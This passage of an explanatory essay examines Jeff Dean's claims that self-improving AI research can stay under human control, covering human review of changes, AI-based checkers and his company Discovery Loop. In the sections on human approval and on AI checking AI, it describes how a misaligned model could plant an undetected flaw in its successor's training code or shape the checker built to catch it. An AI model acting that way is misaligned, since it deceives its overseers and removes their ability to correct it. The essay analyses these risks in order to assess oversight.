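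Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts work, but weaker evidence that they are better than what a good conventional program would have produced, because outsiders cannot rerun the comparison on Google's confidential designs. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Dean was defending his own paper and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip automates only one stage of the 12 to 18 months of design work that Dean described to Patel.

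### Faster research with people still choosing the questions

There is strong evidence that AI speeds up engineering, including timed tasks, the labs' own records and working systems such as AlphaEvolve. The evidence that AI can invent new methods of AI research by itself is much weaker. METR's doubling does not depend on AI doing this, since METR measured what people and AI achieved together. DeepTech reported METR's view that AI was not yet doing major research on its own in the key parts of model training. Dean divided the work between people and AI in a similar way in July 2026, when he said that the scarce skill would be taste, meaning knowing which problems are worth giving to the agents.

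The two bodies of evidence are harder to reconcile about what happens next. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But human judgement could become a bottleneck. If choosing questions and interpreting results used to take a tenth of a researcher's time, and people still do that part at the old speed, AI can't make the researcher more than ten times faster, even if it does everything else instantly. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers are already about ten times faster. So either they have sped up by less than she calculates, or judgement took up very little of their time, or AI is already helping them with judgements that it makes badly on its own.

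## Whether people can steer the process

Dean's view that AI can improve itself safely depends on people staying in charge. When Patel asked about a misaligned model that writes the code for its successors, Dean placed himself "somewhere in the middle" and cited "Shaping AI", a paper he helped write. He later described some safeguards, which address Patel's question more directly than the paper does.

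### The "Shaping AI" paper

In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues asked how researchers and governments could get the most good out of AI in the near term. The nine authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and John Hennessy, chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They worked on it for nine months as volunteers and interviewed about two dozen experts, including Barack Obama and the Nobel-winning chemist John Jumper. In January 2026, Cuéllar and colleagues published a 12-page version in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine.

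They offer five guidelines:

- Build AI that works with people, since a team can do more than either alone and people can step in when a system goes wrong.
- Aim for fields where lower prices greatly increase demand, because higher productivity can create jobs there. The United States had 11 times as many programmers in 2020 as in 1970, although each could do far more.
- Start by automating the drudgery in people's current jobs.
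- Expect the effects to differ between countries. AI may threaten experts' jobs in rich countries and make up for a shortage of experts in poor ones.
- Test AI rigorously, with randomized trials where the stakes are high, and keep monitoring it after release.

The paper also proposes 18 milestones for researchers. One is a smartphone tutor that could teach any child in their own language. Another is an international agency that would judge whether images are fakes. The most detailed is a retraining course that takes three to six months and raises the pay of people earning up to $30,000 a year by at least $15,000. At least half of those who start must finish, and at least half of those who finish must get the raise, so a course could qualify even if only a quarter of the people who started got the raise.

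Cuéllar and colleagues planned a prize of at least $1 million for each milestone and wanted technologists who had grown rich from computing to fund the prizes. They looked at 18 earlier prizes of this kind. Competitors had won 12 outright, in a median of three years.

Cuéllar and colleagues briefly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people. They mention that such a system might contribute to computer science in ways that make AGI systems more capable, which would be a feedback loop. They then set AGI aside, adding only that progress towards it might accelerate the benefits and risks they describe. Beyond this, they do not discuss recursive self-improvement or the possibility that people lose control of AI. The closest they come to these topics is to warn that large numbers of interacting AI agents may behave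 in unexpected ways, and to ask for techniques that could reveal whether a model is lying.

Even the two extremes vary. The paper's introduction contrasts a laissez-faire attitude to AI with government overregulation. Elsewhere the contrast is between "accelerationists" and "doomers", as it is in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of People*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Dean and Patterson. In the interview, Dean contrasted the fear that AI will overwhelm people with the belief that there is nothing to worry about. Someone could oppose heavy regulation and still think an AI takeover likely, so a good case for moderate regulation is no reason to think a takeover unlikely.

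The paper does support Dean's claim that people can steer how AI "is deployed in the world". Cuéllar and colleagues note that the US government bought more than 95% of the computer chips made in 1965, which helped a young industry to mature, and that it later set safety and emissions standards for cars. But those standards came about half a century after companies began mass-producing cars. Cuéllar and colleagues also warn that a technology's harmful side effects are often hard to predict until it is in wide use, and give social networking as the prime example. Patel was worried about a process that might take two years or less, which would leave little time to learn from mistakes.

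### A person approves each change

Dean described three safeguards to Patel. A person decides which changes discovered by an AI system go into the core code. Developers study what a model can do and is likely to do before they deploy it. People use the model through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can see how they use it and set limits.

The interface is a good safeguard against misuse, because the company can refuse a request for help with hacking or close the account. It offers much less protection against the danger Patel had in mind, because a model that does AI research works inside the company and may start long before any customer can use it. Assessing models before deployment would help only if developers did it before using the models themselves. Patel had asked what tests Google would want to run before it let Gemini 4 write AI code, and Dean did not name any.

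Human approval is the most direct safeguard against a runaway feedback loop. If a person must accept each change before it goes into the next model, the loop can't run faster than people can review its results.

That could be a serious constraint. Suppose a lab tests 100,000 ideas, as in Dean's example, and 2% of them work, which was Shazeer's estimate for ideas that a brilliant researcher felt sure about. Someone then has to judge 2,000 changes, which would take one person about a year at an hour each. If the search becomes 100 times faster, as Dean hoped, it will have to wait for review unless the lab has about 100 reviewers, or one who spends only 36 seconds on each change.

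A careful reviewer could still miss things. Shazeer told Patel that promising improvements fail to work well together about half the time, so approving changes one by one isn't safe unless people also test them in combination. He and Dean also said that neural networks tolerate mistakes remarkably well, so a bug might make a model only slightly worse and nobody would notice it. They were talking about accidents, but a misaligned system hiding something in its successor's training code could choose a flaw that did not affect the test scores at all.

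### Using AI to check AI

Shazeer's answer to the control problem was to have language models do the checking. He thought checking is easier than generating for both people and models.

Checking work is often easier than producing it. A computer can check a mathematical proof in far less time than it took someone to find it, and can time a program to see whether a change made it faster. It is harder to check that a long program contains no deliberate flaw. The checker has to examine every part of the program, because the system that wrote it could have hidden a flaw in any part the checker overlooks.

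Earlier in the conversation with Patel, Dean had given an example in which checking clearly takes less work than writing. To produce text quickly, a small model predicts the next four words or word fragments, and a large model then checks all four at once instead of writing them one at a time. This works because the checker is the more capable model and its own predictions define the right answer. In a fast takeoff, the models that people had the most reason to trust as checkers would instead be older and weaker than the system they were checking.

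Patel also objected that AI would eventually write much of the code for the checkers. If a misaligned model helps build the system meant to catch it, a clean report from that system is weak evidence that the model is safe. Dean replied with his rule about human approval, which could in principle cover the checkers too. A lab could also keep using a checker built without AI, but that checker would fall further behind with each generation of models. Patel made the stronger case here, because neither Dean nor Shazeer explained how people would know that an AI checker was still reliable once it was judging work they couldn't follow.

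Shazeer also said Google had a business reason to get good at safety, because safety problems often limit what it can deploy. That gives Google a strong incentive to fix faults customers would notice, such as offensive answers, but a weaker one to fix a model that serves customers well and misbehaves only when writing training code.

### The aircraft comparison

Dean compared AI to aircraft software, where engineers have a good record of building reliable systems for a risky task. Patel replied that nobody puts a 737 in a box with a lot of computing power and takes out "version 1000" a couple of years later.

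Dean's approval rule partly answers this. If people have to accept every change, the process can't reach version 1000 until they have accepted all the changes that led to it. It would then look more like ordinary engineering, but with many more proposals to review.

But the comparison has other weaknesses. Aircraft engineers can write down what a flight-control program has to do and trace each requirement to particular lines of code and tests. Nobody writes a neural network's abilities line by line, and developers often discover them only after training. Aviation has also become safe partly by learning from disasters. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 before regulators grounded the plane and Boeing changed its flight-control software. Aviation's record of learning from crashes offers little reassurance about the kind of mistake Patel was worried about, which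 would leave nobody able to fix it.

Aviation is still a useful example of what taking safety seriously can involve. Manufacturers can't sell an airliner until a regulator has certified it, and they accept the delay. Dean's safeguards, as he described them, leave the decision with the company building the AI.

### How much autonomy is too much

In September 2026, a physics professor called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Dean had told Patel that he, too, did not want a system improving itself with nobody looking at what it was doing. It is harder to say whether a lab that automates most of its research can keep people in control of the rest.

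Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, proposed an alternative to self-improving AI in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025). They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, so that both improve together. They argue that this would be faster as well as safer, in which case labs would have no reason to remove people from the research.

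People's ability to steer the process depends on their continuing to contribute something. Cuéllar and colleagues make the same assumption in their first guideline but cite evidence against it in a footnote. In one study, doctors working with AI identified 86% of skin cancers, up from 81% without it. In another, language models did better on their own than with doctors. Where AI does better alone, keeping a person involved makes the results worse, and a company has to be willing to accept that for the sake of safety.

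A company may be less willing to wait for human reviewers if its competitors don't, because it could fall behind, even if all of them would prefer to be careful. This is an argument for coordination between labs, and some of the pressure for caution has come from inside the industry. In 2026, Anthropic called for preparations for a coordinated slowdown, and that September researchers from several labs issued a warning. Cuéllar and colleagues had thought it best to assume that progress would continue or speed up, which is compatible with wanting the means to slow it down. Dean's safeguards, however, deal only with what happens inside a single company, and oversight there can also fail, as an incident involving OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

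### Discovery Loop

Dean founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with three colleagues from Google, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Alphabet became a founding investor and agreed to supply cloud computing, according to Fortune (2026). About twelve hours after leaving Google, Dean said at a Stanford event that everyone at a small company could concentrate on one goal, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He also said that cloud computing now gave small, well-funded teams computing power that only giants like Google used to have.

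The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' profits. Dean (2026) described that purpose in *Our Seed Round* as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster". This purpose does not require the company to keep a person in charge of its research.

Discovery Loop plans to automate the whole cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, studying the results and trying again. It will first use what it builds to improve its own technology, then move on to other fields. Dean and Shazeer discussed a similar process with Patel, but Dean now runs a company whose success depends on it.

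By 2 December 2026 the company had 43 staff and had raised $1.2 billion. It did not disclose its valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). The investors include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Hennessy, Dean's co-author on "Shaping AI"; and Fei-Fei Li, who questioned Dean at Stanford in October.

Dean wrote that the company had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents work on its models and infrastructure. He also wrote that its staff were at least ten times as productive per person as people he and his colleagues had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. The company's reported target is 20 to 50 times an expert's productivity. Dean was announcing a funding round and trying to recruit people when he wrote this, and outsiders can't check the tenfold figure without the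 metrics.

The number of loops gives a rough idea of how much work human oversight would take. Over about 17 weeks, 5,000 loops come to 42 a day, or about one for each member of staff. (The company has had about 20 running at once, which is a different measure.) If each loop ends with one proposed change, people could look at every change. But one loop might contain many changes, and Discovery Loop intends to run thousands of experiments in parallel. At that scale, 43 people could examine only a small selection, and would probably need AI to choose it.

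### Who is in charge at Discovery Loop

In December 2024 Dean told Patel that "a human" would still be in charge when AI explored ideas for research. The *New York Times* described his new company's goal as AI that improves itself "with little or no help from humans". That wording is the newspaper's, so it doesn't establish that Dean changed his position. Radical Ventures, which co-led the company's funding round, also described the company in stronger terms than Dean uses. It wrote in *Discovery Loop* that the AI proposes an experiment, runs it, learns from the result and "iterates recursively".

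Dean wrote of systems that "enable researchers and engineers" to solve harder problems, which suggests that people will still direct the work. In the same post, though, he wrote that the company's software lets it "automatically improve our systems" using what it observes in experiments. He added that the company has complete control over how its experiments and code changes are made, but he did not say whether anyone approves a change before the company adopts it.

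Both accounts could be true. AI might propose and run every experiment with almost no help, while a person still decided which results to use. That would fit what Dean told Patel, since his safeguard applied to that last step, but a system that also adopted its own changes would not.

Yicai reported that people and AI would propose research ideas together at first, and that the company's long-term aim was to automate more of the process. Le said people were involved because today's models are not very good at coming up with ideas that are both new and worth trying. Dean gave Patel a different reason. If people are there to make up for the models' lack of originality, the company will need them less as the models improve, but if they are there for safety, they will matter more, because a more capable system can do more damage and is harder to check.

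Dean and his co-authors had faced a similar choice in "Shaping AI". They discussed a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that powerful AI could carry out and direct almost everything biologists do. They turned this into a milestone but called it a "scientist's AI collaborator", to keep a person involved for safety and to keep the cost down.

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Neither Discovery Loop's launch announcement nor Dean's December post includes one or explains who can stop a loop that is going wrong.
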